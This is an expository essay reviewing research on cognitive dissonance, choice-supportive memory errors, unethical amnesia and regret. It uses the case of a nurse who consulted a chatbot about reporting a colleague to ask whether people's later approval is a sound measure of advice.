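The reminder made people feel much freer to decline, as intended, but it had no detectable effect on their opinions (d = −0.03, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), so any real effect must be very small. People who wrote in favour of the policy ended up a little less opposed to it than people who wrote about something else (d = 0.26), whether or not they had heard the reminder. They were still firmly against it, at about 2.6 on a nine-point scale.

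Vaidis and colleagues discuss three explanations for the effect that did appear. The first is Festinger's original idea that inconsistency alone causes dissonance, even without a feeling of freedom. The second is Bem's self-perception theory, which they doubt because people who wrote in favor of the policy felt more conflicted and uncomfortable than people who wrote about other things, and the theory doesn't involve such feelings. But the feelings could have been present without causing the change. The third is self-persuasion, in which people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them convincing.

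The data on feelings also do not fit neatly with dissonance theory's claim that discomfort drives people to change their minds. Among people who were free to refuse and wrote in favour of the policy, those who reported more discomfort supported it less afterwards. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2018) linked attitude change to positive emotions in two smaller essay experiments, with 44 and 106 people. However, people who had already relieved their discomfort by changing their minds may have remembered feeling less of it.

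Some dissonance researchers blamed the design. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that people told to write had rated their freedom to decline near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data by how much freedom people said they had felt, regardless of their instructions. Those who wrote for the policy moved towards it only if they reported a lot of freedom. Pauer and colleagues concluded that the feeling of choice does matter.

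The replication team replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) that the reanalysis was exploratory and rests on a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when writing in favour of them and may also be less likely to change her mind. Her strong opinion would then explain both, and feeling free would have had no effect on her attitude. The free-choice experiments have the same self-selection problem, because Pauer and colleagues compared people who had sorted themselves into groups by how they felt.

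Sleegers and colleagues also collected 104 earlier experiments of this kind and found an average of about 17 people per group. Reliably detecting an effect of typical size in social psychology takes about 86 per group. None of the experiments had that many, and none had registered its analysis in advance. Although influential, they are therefore weak evidence that free choice has an effect.

The failure weakens dissonance as the explanation for the corrected free-choice experiments, because the essay experiment was supposed to be the theory's strongest support. It does not undo the free-choice experiments themselves, in which people choose between options without being asked to argue for anything.

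The dispute over freedom also matters less in the nurse's case, because she consulted the chatbot voluntarily and could have ignored it. If people must feel free for their opinions to change, she probably met that condition. The part of the experiment that replicated may apply to her too, because a formal report has to set out the case against the colleague, and writing that case could have made her a little more convinced of it. However, the students' opinions moved only about half a point more than those of people who wrote about something else, and the researchers measured them minutes after the essay.

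### Whether the effect requires a self-image

Some versions of dissonance theory hold that people rationalise their choices to protect their picture of themselves. On this view, the nurse would be uncomfortable because a sensible, decent person doesn't wreck a colleague's career without good reason. Vaidis and colleagues cite earlier free-choice studies suggesting that people who define themselves mainly through their relationships rationalise their choices less than people who think of themselves as independent. Those studies predate Chen and Risen's criticism, so some of the difference could be an artefact.

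*When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. After choosing between options, the infants tended to avoid the one they had passed over, much as adults do. The researchers concluded that the infants' preferences had changed, and that neither a taste for novelty nor an existing liking for one of the options explained the result. Ruling out an existing liking matters most because an infant who picks one toy over another has shown which she already prefers, like the child choosing between fruits in Chen and Risen's example.

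If the result holds, choosing can change the preferences of infants, who have little experience of decisions and no developed idea of what sort of person they are. That counts against any theory that always attributes the effect to protecting one's self-image. Bem's account is also harder to apply, since it's not obvious that infants infer their own tastes from their behaviour. Lee and Daunizeau's account may fit the result better, but only if infants can be said to deliberate.

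Adults may still have reasons to change their minds that infants lack. People care much more about being good than about having picked the better poster, so if self-image does add to the effect, it should add most in moral decisions. The corrected effect from studies of posters and holidays would then understate the effect on the nurse.

### Moral attitudes after a moral act

The best-known experiment on this question, from the early years of dissonance theory, is Judson Mills's *Changes in moral attitudes following temptation* (1958). In the standard textbook account, Mills asked sixth-grade pupils, aged about eleven or twelve, how they felt about cheating. He then entered them in a prize contest that was hard to win honestly and easy to cheat in. When he asked again afterwards, pupils who had cheated were generally more lenient about cheating than before, and those who had resisted were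 more severe.

If the same thing happened on a hospital ward, nurses who reported an error would become stricter about errors, and nurses who kept quiet would become more forgiving. Both groups would then endorse the decision they had made.

Mills's pupils, however, decided for themselves whether to cheat, which raises the problem of self-selection. Its seriousness depends on whom Mills compared the cheaters with. If he compared them with honest pupils who had given the same first answers, the choice-information artefact could produce his pattern by itself, because pupils who were more lenient than their first answers suggested would have been more likely to cheat.

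Comparing each group's average before and after, without matching the pupils, largely avoids this problem, because errors in the first answers should then cancel out. But a pupil's view of cheating may have softened between the first questionnaire and the contest, perhaps because he had heard that everyone cheats, and he may have cheated for that reason. His attitude would really have changed, but the change would have caused the cheating rather than resulted from it.

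An experimenter can prevent pupils from sorting themselves by randomly assigning them to a strong or weak temptation, then comparing everyone in the two groups, cheaters and honest pupils alike. Another solution, which Johansson and colleagues take from Risen and Chen, is to have all participants make the same choice. The essay experiments do roughly that, but few ethics committees would approve a study that got every child in a class to cheat.

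The closest modern evidence concerns politics. In the first of two experiments in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), 140 people stated their opinions on current political issues. The researchers used a technique called choice blindness, secretly changing some of each person's answers to the opposite view and then presenting them as the person's own. The two experiments indicated that people who came to believe the altered answers were their own, and made up reasons for them, changed their actual opinions in a lasting way.

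Because the researchers decided which answers to alter, the participants did not sort themselves by their existing beliefs, at least until some noticed the trick. People with extreme opinions are more likely to notice, so those who accept the altered answers probably have the weakest views. The finding fits self-perception and self-persuasion well. It is hard to explain by deliberation before a choice, because the participants had never chosen the altered position. However, they had only answered a questionnaire, and their answers had no serious personal consequences, such as losing a friend.

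The evidence that acting on a moral judgement changes it is therefore very thin. It rests mainly on a 1950s classroom experiment whose participants sorted themselves into groups, and on analogies with politics and tuition fees. No study as large as the 39-laboratory one has tested whether making a moral decision leaves people more convinced that it was right. The effect is plausible for the nurse and may be stronger than in choices between posters, but nobody has measured it in a decision like hers.

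Any such test would also have to ask about factual beliefs, not just moral principles. *Cognitive Dissonance*, an open textbook chapter by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, illustrates the theory with Paul, who speaks passionately against animal cruelty but enjoys eating meat. He can reconcile the two by deciding that "ethical meat" does no harm, which changes his belief about the facts but not his principle. The nurse could likewise go on valuing loyalty as much as before, but come to believe that the wrong dose was more dangerous than it really was.

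## How people misremember the options they chose and rejected

The nurse might also come to believe that the dose was more dangerous than it was because her memory of that evening had changed. After a decision, people's memory errors tend to favour the option they chose or count against the one they rejected. Psychologists call this choice-supportive misremembering. It differs from choice-induced preference change, in which a person can remember both options accurately and still come to value them differently.

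### Working out where a detail came from

People often remember a detail without remembering its source. Six months later, the nurse may recall the thought "he'd get a chance to explain himself" and have to work out whether it was a reason to file a formal report or to talk to him privately. Psychologists call this process source monitoring.

When people have little other information, they rely on general knowledge. Someone who has listened to a Democrat and a Republican is likely to attribute "I'm pro-choice" to the Democrat, even if the Republican said it. Knowing what you chose can act as a clue in the same way. The nurse presumably chose the option that seemed better, so if she can't remember which option had a particular good point, it more probably belonged to the one she chose. This is a sensible guess, but if she makes it often enough, her errors will mostly favor the option she chose.

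Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, tested whether people misremember the options they chose and rejected. They asked students to choose between two hypothetical job candidates, blind dates or roommates, each described by a list of good and bad features. One roommate was good at resolving conflicts but often got drunk enough at parties to pass out. The other was happy to lend out a car but left dirty laundry around the room. After 5 or 45 minutes of unrelated questionnaires, the students saw a list that mixed features they had read with new ones. They said whether each feature belonged to one option, the other or neither.

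Simply counting the errors that favoured the chosen option would have been misleading, because some options were more popular than others. Of the 142 students who compared the job candidates, 103 chose the same one. If all 142 had tended to wrongly credit good points to that candidate, whatever their own choice, most of them would have looked biased towards the option they chose, even though choosing it had not caused their errors.

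Mather and colleagues avoided this with what they called an asymmetry score. For each student they calculated how far memory favoured option A:

(share of good points credited to A + share of faults credited to B) − (share of faults credited to A + share of good points credited to B)

They then expressed each result as a distance from the average for that scenario, in standard deviations, and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. In a hypothetical scenario, the average is 0.3 in A's favour and the standard deviation is 0.4. A student who chose A and has a result of 0.5 gets a score of +0.5. A student who chose B and has a result of 0.1 also gets +0.5 after the sign is reversed, because she remembers A as better, but less strongly than average. If choices and memories were unrelated, the scores would average zero however popular A was. They would also average zero if everyone chose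 A, so the method can miss a real bias, but an option's popularity alone cannot create the appearance of one.

| Scenario | Students | Delay | All features | Good points | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 142 | 5 min | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Blind dates | 75 | 45 min | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Roommates | 77 | 45 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Roommates, second group | 172 | 5 min | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
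| Roommates, asked to reject one | 207 | 5 min | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The overall score was reliably above zero in every group. Most of the bias was in how students remembered good points. They remembered faults better, and among the features they recognised, they matched 84 to 95 per cent of the faults to the right option, compared with 74 to 87 per cent of the good points. If the nurse's memory works the same way, she will probably remember that it was the report that hurt her colleague. She is more likely to misremember which option had which advantages.

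The score accounts for popularity but not for individual taste. A student who was struck by the offer of a car might choose that roommate and also remember the car, so that both the choice and the memory came from what caught her eye while reading. Chen and Risen found a similar problem in the free-choice paradigm. Mather and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation comes from the new features, which nobody could have noticed while reading. Students tended to credit these to the chosen option too, reliably so in three of the five groups. But a student might have guessed from her liking for a roommate rather than from knowing she had chosen her. Later work points towards knowledge of the choice, since people who are mistaken about which option they took misremember in favour of the one they think they took.

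None of the students had to live with anyone on the list, so Mather and colleagues infer that the bias doesn't need strong emotion. They suggest that a wish to have chosen well could make it stronger in real decisions, but they also point out that people have richer memories of important decisions, which makes this kind of mistake less likely. It is hard to guess which effect would be stronger for the nurse.

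### Four kinds of error

In *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) searched for every study in which people chose between options with several features and then took a memory test. They found only a dozen papers and sorted the memory errors into four types. In the nurse's case, the rejected option could be a private talk with her colleague.

Misattribution means remembering a real feature but attaching it to the wrong option. For example, the chatbot might have said that a private talk would be the quickest way to learn what went wrong, and the nurse might later remember speed as an advantage of the report. Lind and colleagues consider the evidence for misattribution solid, at least when researchers test memory by recognition, as Mather and colleagues did. All the studies that tested for misattribution found it.

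Fact distortion is linking a feature to the right option but misremembering its value. For example, the patient received twice the prescribed dose, but the nurse remembers it as four times. Only two of the papers examined this. Both found it, but Lind and colleagues think there is too little research for firm conclusions.

A false memory is a memory of something that was never there. For example, the nurse might remember reading that her colleague had made a similar mistake in the spring, though neither she nor the chatbot had mentioned one. There is little evidence for such memories, and it is indirect. It comes mainly from recognition tests in which people attributed new features to the option they had chosen, and they may have been guessing rather than remembering.

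In selective forgetting, people forget details that count against their choice. The nurse remembers that a report would warn other wards, but forgets that it would stay on her colleague's file. Mather and colleagues found a similar pattern for good points in some scenarios, but not for faults. For example, students who chose the first of two blind dates recognised 83 per cent of that person's good points and 65 per cent of the other's. Depping and Freund looked for selective forgetting in choices between travel packages and between hospitals, and found no bias towards the chosen option. Lind and colleagues call the evidence for selective forgetting weak.

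Older studies of selective memory used decisions closer to the nurse's. In work that Mather and colleagues cite, people who had decided whether to admit a hypothetical patient to hospital recalled more information that supported their decision. People who had decided which of two characters in a detective story was guilty remembered more clues against that character. But these results don't show that the decision changed the memory, because someone who happened to notice more clues against one character would be more likely to accuse that character.

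Even the solid part of this evidence is hard to apply to the nurse. In an interview, she would have to recall her reasons unaided rather than sort a list of features, and the clearest test of free recall in the review, Depping and Freund's, found no effect. The longest delay in any of the studies was two days. Lind and colleagues also excluded experiments in which people learned something new between the choice and the test, because the new information could distort memory on its own. The nurse would learn a good deal in six months, including how the investigation ended.

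### Distortion before and after the choice

People can form distorted memories of their options while they are still deciding. In Russo's experiments, people judged new information too favourably to the option they were leaning towards, and people who do this may also remember the information that way. In experiments by DeKay and colleagues, covered in Lind's review, people chose between apartments and took a memory test immediately afterwards. The more they had distorted a feature in favour of the leading apartment while deciding, the more distorted their memory of it was. The researchers concluded that people had stored the facts wrongly from the start, and that this could explain the errors without any further distortion after the choice.

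Svenson and colleagues argued that the errors in recall arise after the choice, because their participants, mostly students, could see all the correct figures while deciding which of two patients should have surgery. This is suggestive but not conclusive, as a person can look at a figure and store only "quite high". Participants distorted figures that conflicted with their decision more than the figure that had mattered most to it, and mostly by remembering the chosen option as better than it was. The distortion therefore looks like consolidation, the process by which people strengthen a decision they have already made.

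If the nurse's memory shifted in the months after the report, an interview the next morning or notes she made on the day would give a more accurate account. If it shifted while she was deciding, an interview the next morning would be too late. Lind and colleagues suggest that early distortion may be more likely when people receive information piece by piece, though no study has tested this systematically. A chatbot's reply arrives piece by piece, so if its opening recommendation affected how the nurse read the rest, she may have stored a distorted version from the start.

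### Memory for one's own wrongdoing

Choosing a roommate reveals little about a person's character, but the nurse has reason to care whether she treated her colleague decently. The best-known claim about how people remember their own moral conduct comes from Kouchaki and Gino (2016), in *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*. Across nine experiments with more than 2,100 people, they reported that memories of one's own unethical acts grow less clear and vivid than memories of other acts, an effect they called unethical amnesia. In one experiment, which Pacific Standard's *Memories of Unethical Behavior Fade Over Time* describes, 43 per cent of participants cheated to some extent in a coin-toss game. The cheaters later remembered the game less well than the others did, but remembered that night's dinner just as well. This shows that cheaters don't simply have poor memories,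 though they may have paid less attention to the game.

The finding has not held up well. Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018), in *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions*, point out that eight of the nine experiments measured only how clear a memory felt. The ninth measured accuracy by asking 88 people to imagine themselves as a student who either did or did not cheat in a chemistry exam, then testing them a week later with 18 true-or-false questions about the story. Those who had imagined cheating got 14.37 right on average and the others 15.23, a difference that was only just significant (p = .049).

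Stanley and colleagues repeated this experiment with 228 people and found a difference in the opposite direction, with an average of 13.15 right for the cheating story and 12.52 for the honest one. They found almost no difference in a second attempt with 232 people. In a third, they gave 228 people a new story about a driver who hits a parked car and may or may not leave a note, and found no reliable difference. All of these acts were imaginary, so the results are weaker evidence of how people remember what they have really done.

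Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, retested one central result from each of 26 papers. For Kouchaki and Gino's paper, they recruited 584 people. The original experiment had 258, so it cannot have been the 88-person experiment on accuracy. FORRT's replication database lists both this attempt and Stanley's as failures in its entry *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*. Fourteen of the 26 results did replicate, so the method could confirm a finding.

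On Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's co-authors state who collected and held the data for their joint papers, Kouchaki reports that Gino was involved in data collection for three of the nine experiments. Kouchaki never had the raw data for those three and so could not check them, though this is not evidence of a fault in them.

Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval (2020), in *Unethical amnesia responds more to instrumental than to hedonic motives*, studied when people forget their own cheating. According to the summary reproduced by Bownds (2020), people forgot their lies more when forgetting gave them an excuse to avoid behaving responsibly later; wanting to think well of themselves was not enough. If so, a nurse with nothing else to gain from forgetting would have little reason to forget.

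*Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence from five experiments with 3,190 people. Each participant split a sum of money five times, each time with a different anonymous partner. Later (after about five minutes in the laboratory versions), the researchers unexpectedly asked participants what percentage they had given away on average, and paid them for accurate answers. People tended to remember giving more than they had.

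In four of the experiments, the researchers asked people beforehand what split would be fair. Those who then gave less than their own standard remembered being more generous than they had been. This error was d = 0.54, 0.30 and 0.40 in the three experiments where they chose freely. People who met their own standard showed practically no bias (d = 0.02 to 0.04), even those who gave little because they thought little was fair.

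This pattern could have innocent explanations. Someone who gave nothing can only err upwards, and a person who can't remember what she gave might reasonably guess that she gave what she normally considers fair. If people were guessing this way, those who gave more than they thought fair should remember giving less than they did. Carlson and colleagues tested this and found no such tendency.

In one study, researchers made 579 new participants carry out the same transfers that earlier participants had chosen. Those who had to copy stingy participants showed no significant memory bias (d = 0.11), while the stingy participants themselves had shown a clear one (d = 0.42). Among participants who were forced to copy a transfer that fell short of their own standard, the bias appeared only in those who still felt responsible for the result. This last comparison is weaker because participants were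 not randomly assigned to feel responsible.

The pattern has held in several large samples, but the same team collected all of them. The sums were also small, at 10 to 30 cents per decision in the online experiments, and Carlson and colleagues suspect that people remember serious wrongs better. Stanley and colleagues cite interviews in which convicted murderers described their crimes more vividly than happy events, though vivid memories can be inaccurate.

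If Carlson's finding extends to decisions like the nurse's, her memory would be most distorted in the cases where her approval most needs checking. Suppose she believes that a decent person hears a colleague's side before reporting him, but she followed advice to report him at once. She would then have a motive to misremember, and might recall a short conversation in the corridor as a proper chance for him to explain. She would have no such motive if she had met her own standard. People who followed bad advice against their own principles would therefore remember acting more in line with those principles than they did, and would be more likely to approve of the advice.

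### Judging the decision from an altered memory

Unless she kept a record, a person looking back on a decision has to judge it from her memory of the options. Suppose the nurse saw three advantages in reporting and three in a private talk, all about equally important. If she later remembers one advantage of the talk as an advantage of reporting, the count becomes four against two. She can then weigh the options carefully and honestly and conclude that the choice was fairly easy. Anthropic's standard of what a person would endorse on reflection has the same weakness if people reflect on misremembered facts.

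Reflecting on a choice may even make memory of it more biased. In an experiment that Lind and colleagues describe, after making a choice, some people thought about how they had felt about the options, others went over the details, and a third group did something unrelated. Among younger adults, thinking about feelings increased the bias, although the groups remembered the options' features equally well. A nurse who often thinks back on how heavy a decision felt may therefore remember her options with more bias, but a single experiment on hypothetical choices is weak evidence for this.

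More encouragingly, Carlson's participants were less confident when their errors were larger (correlations between −0.55 and −0.64). Asking the nurse how sure she is of the details might therefore help an interviewer more than one would expect, if confidence is still any guide after six months instead of five minutes. People can also admit to old mistakes fairly comfortably. According to Stanley and De Brigard (2019), those who do remember past wrongs compare recent ones with more distant ones in a way that lets them see moral improvement. On that account, "I handled it badly, but I've learned" becomes easier to say as time passes.

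### What a saved chat can correct

Unlike most people facing a moral problem, someone who consulted a chatbot may have a written record. If the nurse kept hers, she can look up the dose she typed and see that the chatbot gave speed as a reason for the private talk. The record is a good remedy for misattribution, the best-supported of the four errors. It is less useful for false memories, because even if the chat contains no earlier mistake by her colleague, she may have heard about one on the ward.

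Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to report a man's error. The transcript records what she told the chatbot, not necessarily what happened. If she was already leaning towards a report, she may have described the error more fully than his explanation, and left out that she had quarrelled with him the week before. Any distortion from before she typed is in the transcript too, so rereading it will confirm the mistake. The transcript also leaves out whatever came after she closed the window, such as a call to a friend that night or the thought that finally decided her.

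Rereading the chat also exposes her to the chatbot's argument again. A reply that recommends reporting will usually spend more words on the reasons for it, and she may find them as convincing as she did before. An interviewer could partly avoid this by asking her to write down what she remembers in favour of each option before she opens the chat. Comparing her notes with the chat would then show which option her errors favour. If they favour the private talk about as often as the report, they are probably due to ordinary forgetting.

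One person makes too few errors for that comparison to mean much, but a developer could pool data from many users, with their consent, and calculate something like Mather's asymmetry score. The pool would need to include a fair number of people who rejected the chatbot's advice, because if nearly everyone followed it, the score would be close to zero however badly they misremembered.

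## When people regret a decision and when they do not

Even if the nurse remembers that evening accurately, it may trouble her much less after six months than after a week. How fast her regret fades may depend on whether she acted or held back, as well as on whether she decided well.

### Regret, disappointment and self-blame

Regret is the painful feeling that one's situation would be better if one had decided differently. *Past and future regret and missed opportunities* contrasts it with simpler emotions such as anger and sadness, which even a newborn can feel, because regret requires imagining an alternative. Disappointment does too, but one imagines different circumstances rather than a different decision. If the hospital loses the nurse's report, she may be disappointed in the hospital without regretting that she filed it. If she thinks she should have spoken to her colleague first,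 she regrets her choice. An interviewer who asks "are you happy with how it turned out?" will pick up both feelings, although only regret is about the decision.

*Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making* describes decision justification theory, which traces regret to two sources. People may regret an outcome because it is worse than what might have been, or they may blame themselves because they know they decided badly, in haste or without good reason. A chatbot could reduce this self-blame without giving good advice, since a nurse who followed its page of reasons can tell herself that she decided carefully.

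Evidence that justification protects people from regret is mixed. In *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets*, a survey of life regrets, people who felt more justified in a decision they regretted tended to regret it less intensely. But one experiment in the review of regret and related emotions found no such benefit.

### Actions at first, inactions later

Laboratory research long suggested that people regret actions more than failures to act. In an example by Kahneman and Tversky, two investors each miss out on $1,200. One sold the better share to buy the worse one, while the other held the worse share and decided against switching. When asked who would feel more regret, 92 per cent of people chose the investor who had switched. People find it easier to imagine not having done something they did than to imagine having done something they did not do.

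Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, noticed that people looking back on their lives seem to regret what they did not do more than what they did. When they telephoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, three-quarters said they had more regret about things they had not done. In interviews and questionnaires, another 77 people described 213 regrets. Ten concerned events beyond the person's control, and of the rest, 63 per cent were failures to act. Missed education and failing to seize the moment came up most often.

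Gilovich and Medvec suggested that people regret actions more at first and inactions more later. They gave 80 students a story about Dave, who considers moving to another university but stays, and Jim, who moves. Both decisions turn out badly. Seventy-six per cent of the students thought Jim would feel more regret on learning of his mistake, but 64 per cent thought Dave would feel more in the long run. The researchers then approached 32 adults in public places and asked each to recall their most regrettable action and inaction from the past week and from their whole life. Fifty-three per cent regretted the action more when recalling the past week, compared with 16 per cent when recalling their whole life.

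Researchers have proposed several reasons why, over time, people tend to regret what they did not do more than what they did. People often repair bad actions, for example by divorcing or changing jobs, while those who did nothing tend to go on doing nothing. The harm from an action is limited to what happened, and some good may have come of it, whereas the benefits people missed by holding back can keep growing in their imagination. The fears that held them back also seem less serious later. Former Cornell students thought an extra course would have been less of a burden than current students thought it would be.

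Another proposed cause is post-decision dissonance. Gilovich and Medvec report from separate experiments that people do more to reduce dissonance after a bad action than after a bad failure to act. If so, the nurse's regret about reporting would be strongest in the first weeks, and the discomfort would prompt her to talk herself out of that regret. If she had kept quiet, she would have felt less discomfort at first and had less reason to rationalise, so her doubts might last longer.

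### How well the pattern has held up

Yeung (2021), in *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, repeated four of the five studies in a preregistered replication with 988 people recruited online. The general question about life regrets and both versions of the Dave and Jim story reproduced the original pattern, but with weaker effects. The study of people's own recent and lifelong regrets did not reproduce it. On a scale where 0 means no preference for either kind of regret and 1 means complete agreement, the lifetime result was 0.56 in the original study and 0.04 in the replication. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* lists the outcome as mixed.

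The study that failed matters most for the nurse because it compared people's own recent regrets with their old ones. The Dave and Jim story shows what people believe about regret, which may differ from what they feel.

Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, ran the same study at a Chicago museum devoted to the science of thinking. Visitors received a card asking about their biggest regrets from either the last few days or their whole life. They wrote down one action and one inaction, then hung the card on one of two pegs to show which they regretted more.

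| Share who regretted the action more | Recent regrets | Lifetime regrets |
|---|---|---|
| Gilovich and Medvec (32 people, asked about both periods) | 53% | 16% |
| Richardson and Gilovich (2,600 people, asked about one period) | 58% | 51% |

The change over time was statistically reliable but only seven percentage points, compared with 37 in the original. Lifetime regrets in the museum were split about evenly. Richardson and Gilovich call this a partial replication. They suggest that many visitors may have been children, who have had little time to accumulate missed opportunities, but the museum's cards did not record ages in a way that could confirm this.

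The survey of life regrets is even less favourable. Its respondents reported more regrets of inaction than of action, but the regrets of action were slightly more intense, and neither kind changed reliably in intensity with time. All of these studies compared different regrets of different ages, and none followed a single regret from its first week to its tenth year. Some regrets of inaction, such as seeing too little of one's children, usually take years to form. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about whether the nurse's own regret would fade.

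Researchers have also disagreed about how much old regrets of inaction hurt. Daniel Kahneman argued that they are mostly wistful, and he examined the disagreement jointly with Gilovich and Medvec. Their paper, *Varieties of regret*, found that regrets of action mainly bring "hot" emotions such as anger, while regrets of inaction bring both wistfulness and despair. A person who is only wistful about having kept quiet might still tell an interviewer that keeping quiet was right.

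Regret about moral inaction could follow yet another pattern. *Repenting Hyperopia* reports that people who choose work over pleasure regret it more as time passes, because guilt about indulgence fades while the feeling of having missed out persists. "Virtue" in that research means self-discipline, not doing right by others. But if guilt generally fades faster than a sense of missed opportunity, a nurse who felt guilty about keeping quiet might come to terms with it sooner than Gilovich and Medvec's pattern implies.

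### Decisions that people cannot undo

Brehm tied up each woman's chosen article with string so that she would be sure of keeping it. That certainty may affect how much people like what they chose. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, had photography students choose which of their prints to keep. Only some could change their minds later. Students expected this to make no difference to how much they liked the prints, but those who could change their minds liked theirs less.

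Gilbert and Ebert argue that being able to change a decision interferes with the processes that normally make people satisfied with what they have chosen. People who can still swap their print have a reason to keep looking for its faults, while those who must keep it have more reason to notice what is good about it. The choice-information artefact is a less serious problem here than in Brehm's design. Everyone chose a print before the comparison, so whatever the choice revealed about their tastes should have affected both groups alike.

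No one has tested this result on the scale of the museum study, and choosing a print is very different from filing a formal complaint. If the result does extend to moral decisions, the nurse might come to terms with reporting more easily than with silence, even if the two were equally good decisions. She can't withdraw her report once the hospital has begun an investigation, but if she had kept quiet, she could have changed her mind on any later shift. A chatbot that advised irreversible steps would then get more approval than one that advised waiting.

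### Regret that people expect and do not feel

People may also regret their decisions less than they expected. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge, Risen and Wilson, 2004) found that students overestimated how much more regret they would feel after nearly winning a contest than after clearly losing it. Subway riders likewise overestimated how much more regret and self-blame they would feel after nearly catching a train than after clearly missing one. The researchers think that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise, for example by blaming the ticket barrier when they miss a train by seconds.

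This result concerns only the *extra* regret from a near miss, and the losses were trivial. It does not show that people regret everything less than they expect.

Later studies differ on whether people overestimate their future regret. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people who had made reasonably high offers in a negotiation and unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. In a second study, on course marks, students slightly underestimated their regret. In *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008) used a pricing game that people lost by a narrow or a wide margin. Narrow losers felt more regret than people who only imagined losing narrowly.

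So the evidence does not justify assuming that the nurse would overestimate her regret. If she did, and later felt none, that would show only that her forecast was wrong, not that she had chosen well.

### When researchers observe both choices

*Endorsement either way* means that a person would have approved of their decision afterwards whichever option they had taken. A high approval rate among people who took one option does not show how many of them would have approved of the other if they had taken it. Nobody can observe the same nurse both reporting and keeping quiet, but researchers can compare similar groups of people who made different choices.

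Steven Levitt's *Heads or Tails* (2021) comes closest to a controlled test of this for major decisions. People who could not make up their minds tossed a virtual coin on a website, which advised a change on heads and staying put on tails. They tossed the coin more than 20,000 times, often over whether to quit a job or end a relationship, and Levitt surveyed them two and six months later.

Heads meant making a change and tails meant staying. People who got heads were roughly 25 per cent more likely to report having made a change than people who got tails, though many ignored the result. For important decisions, those who got heads were happier after six months and more satisfied with their decision than those who got tails.

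Levitt compared people by how their coin landed rather than by what they did, which avoids the self-selection problem in Mills's study of cheating. People who made a change, whatever the coin showed, were also happier and more inclined to say they would decide the same way again, but their satisfaction could reflect the kind of people they were rather than the change itself.

A coin has no insight, so these results bear directly on the worry about a chatbot that picks its moral advice at random. If people approved equally of whatever they did, the heads and tails groups should have been equally satisfied, but they were not. People's approval must therefore have depended at least partly on which choice they made.

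Levitt interprets his findings to mean that people are too cautious about big changes. Another possibility is that people come to approve of a change because they made it, as Gilovich and Medvec describe stronger dissonance reduction after action than after inaction. The gain in general happiness is some evidence against this explanation, because a person can rationalise a resignation without becoming happier overall. But participants rated their own happiness, and those whose change went well may have been keener to answer the surveys. Levitt partly checked the self-ratings by also asking participants to name a friend or relative who could report on them.

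Participants had volunteered to let a coin advise them, so they were probably close to undecided. People who take a dilemma to a chatbot may be too. Few of the participants' decisions were moral ones in the nurse's sense, though ending a relationship can come close.

The Turnaway Study followed women who sought an abortion, a decision many people regard as a moral one, at 30 American clinics between 2008 and 2010. Some obtained one, and the clinics turned others away because they were too far into pregnancy. In *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, Rocca and colleagues (2020) analysed interviews with 667 women who had obtained one. They estimated that 97.5 per cent thought the decision was right about a week afterwards, and 99 per cent thought so at five years. About half had found the decision difficult.

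The women whom clinics turned away also largely stopped wishing they could have had the abortion. Diana Greene Foster, who led the research, reports in her book *The Turnaway Study* (2020) that 65 per cent still wished this a week after the refusal, 12 per cent after the birth, and about 4 per cent at five years.

In the end, then, almost none of the women in either group wished they had taken the other path. But women in one group were judging a decision they had made, while women in the other were saying whether they still wanted something a clinic had refused them. A woman can stop wishing for a different past without thinking the refusal was right, and whether being glad afterwards could justify a decision is a separate question. The result for those turned away is closer to adaptation than to endorsement, and it contrasts with an experiment in the review of regret and related emotions,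 in which people who had to take an option they did not want regretted it more than free choosers did.

The figures also do not show that choosing caused the approval among women on the other path. Almost all of them approved of the decision within a week, so approval had little room to grow over five years. Most had probably decided before they reached the clinic, though a week is long enough for some rationalisation.

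Low participation also limits the findings. About 38 per cent of eligible women agreed to take part, and roughly two in five of those had dropped out by the fifth year. If women with regrets were more likely to refuse or to stop answering, approval would look higher than it was, though the reverse is also possible. Since 99 per cent approved, a large bias of this kind would be unlikely to hide a majority who did not, but it could easily hide a modest number who changed their minds.

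Levitt's participants approved of one path more than the other, while in the Turnaway interviews few people on either path wished for the alternative. The difference may come from how far people can adapt to the outcome and whether the alternative remains open. For example, someone who stays in a bad job faces it every day and could still leave.

### Regret after taking advice

Advice can increase people's regret when they follow it against their better judgment, even though they have someone else to blame. *Ignoring Your Better Judgment Increases Regret and Self-Blame*, in Neuroscience News, reports on five studies by Kaitlin Woolley and Sunita Sah of Cornell University. Across the studies, about 3,200 people chose between two lotteries, one of which had clearly better prizes. Some heard from an adviser who knew no more than they did and recommended the worse lottery. In four of the studies,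 participants then received the lowest prize, 10 cents.

People who had followed the bad recommendation felt more culpable than people who had chosen alone. They thought more about how easily they could have ignored the adviser and got the better prize, which made them feel they had been in control. People who compared the situations in advance had expected that following someone else's suggestion would make them feel less culpable.

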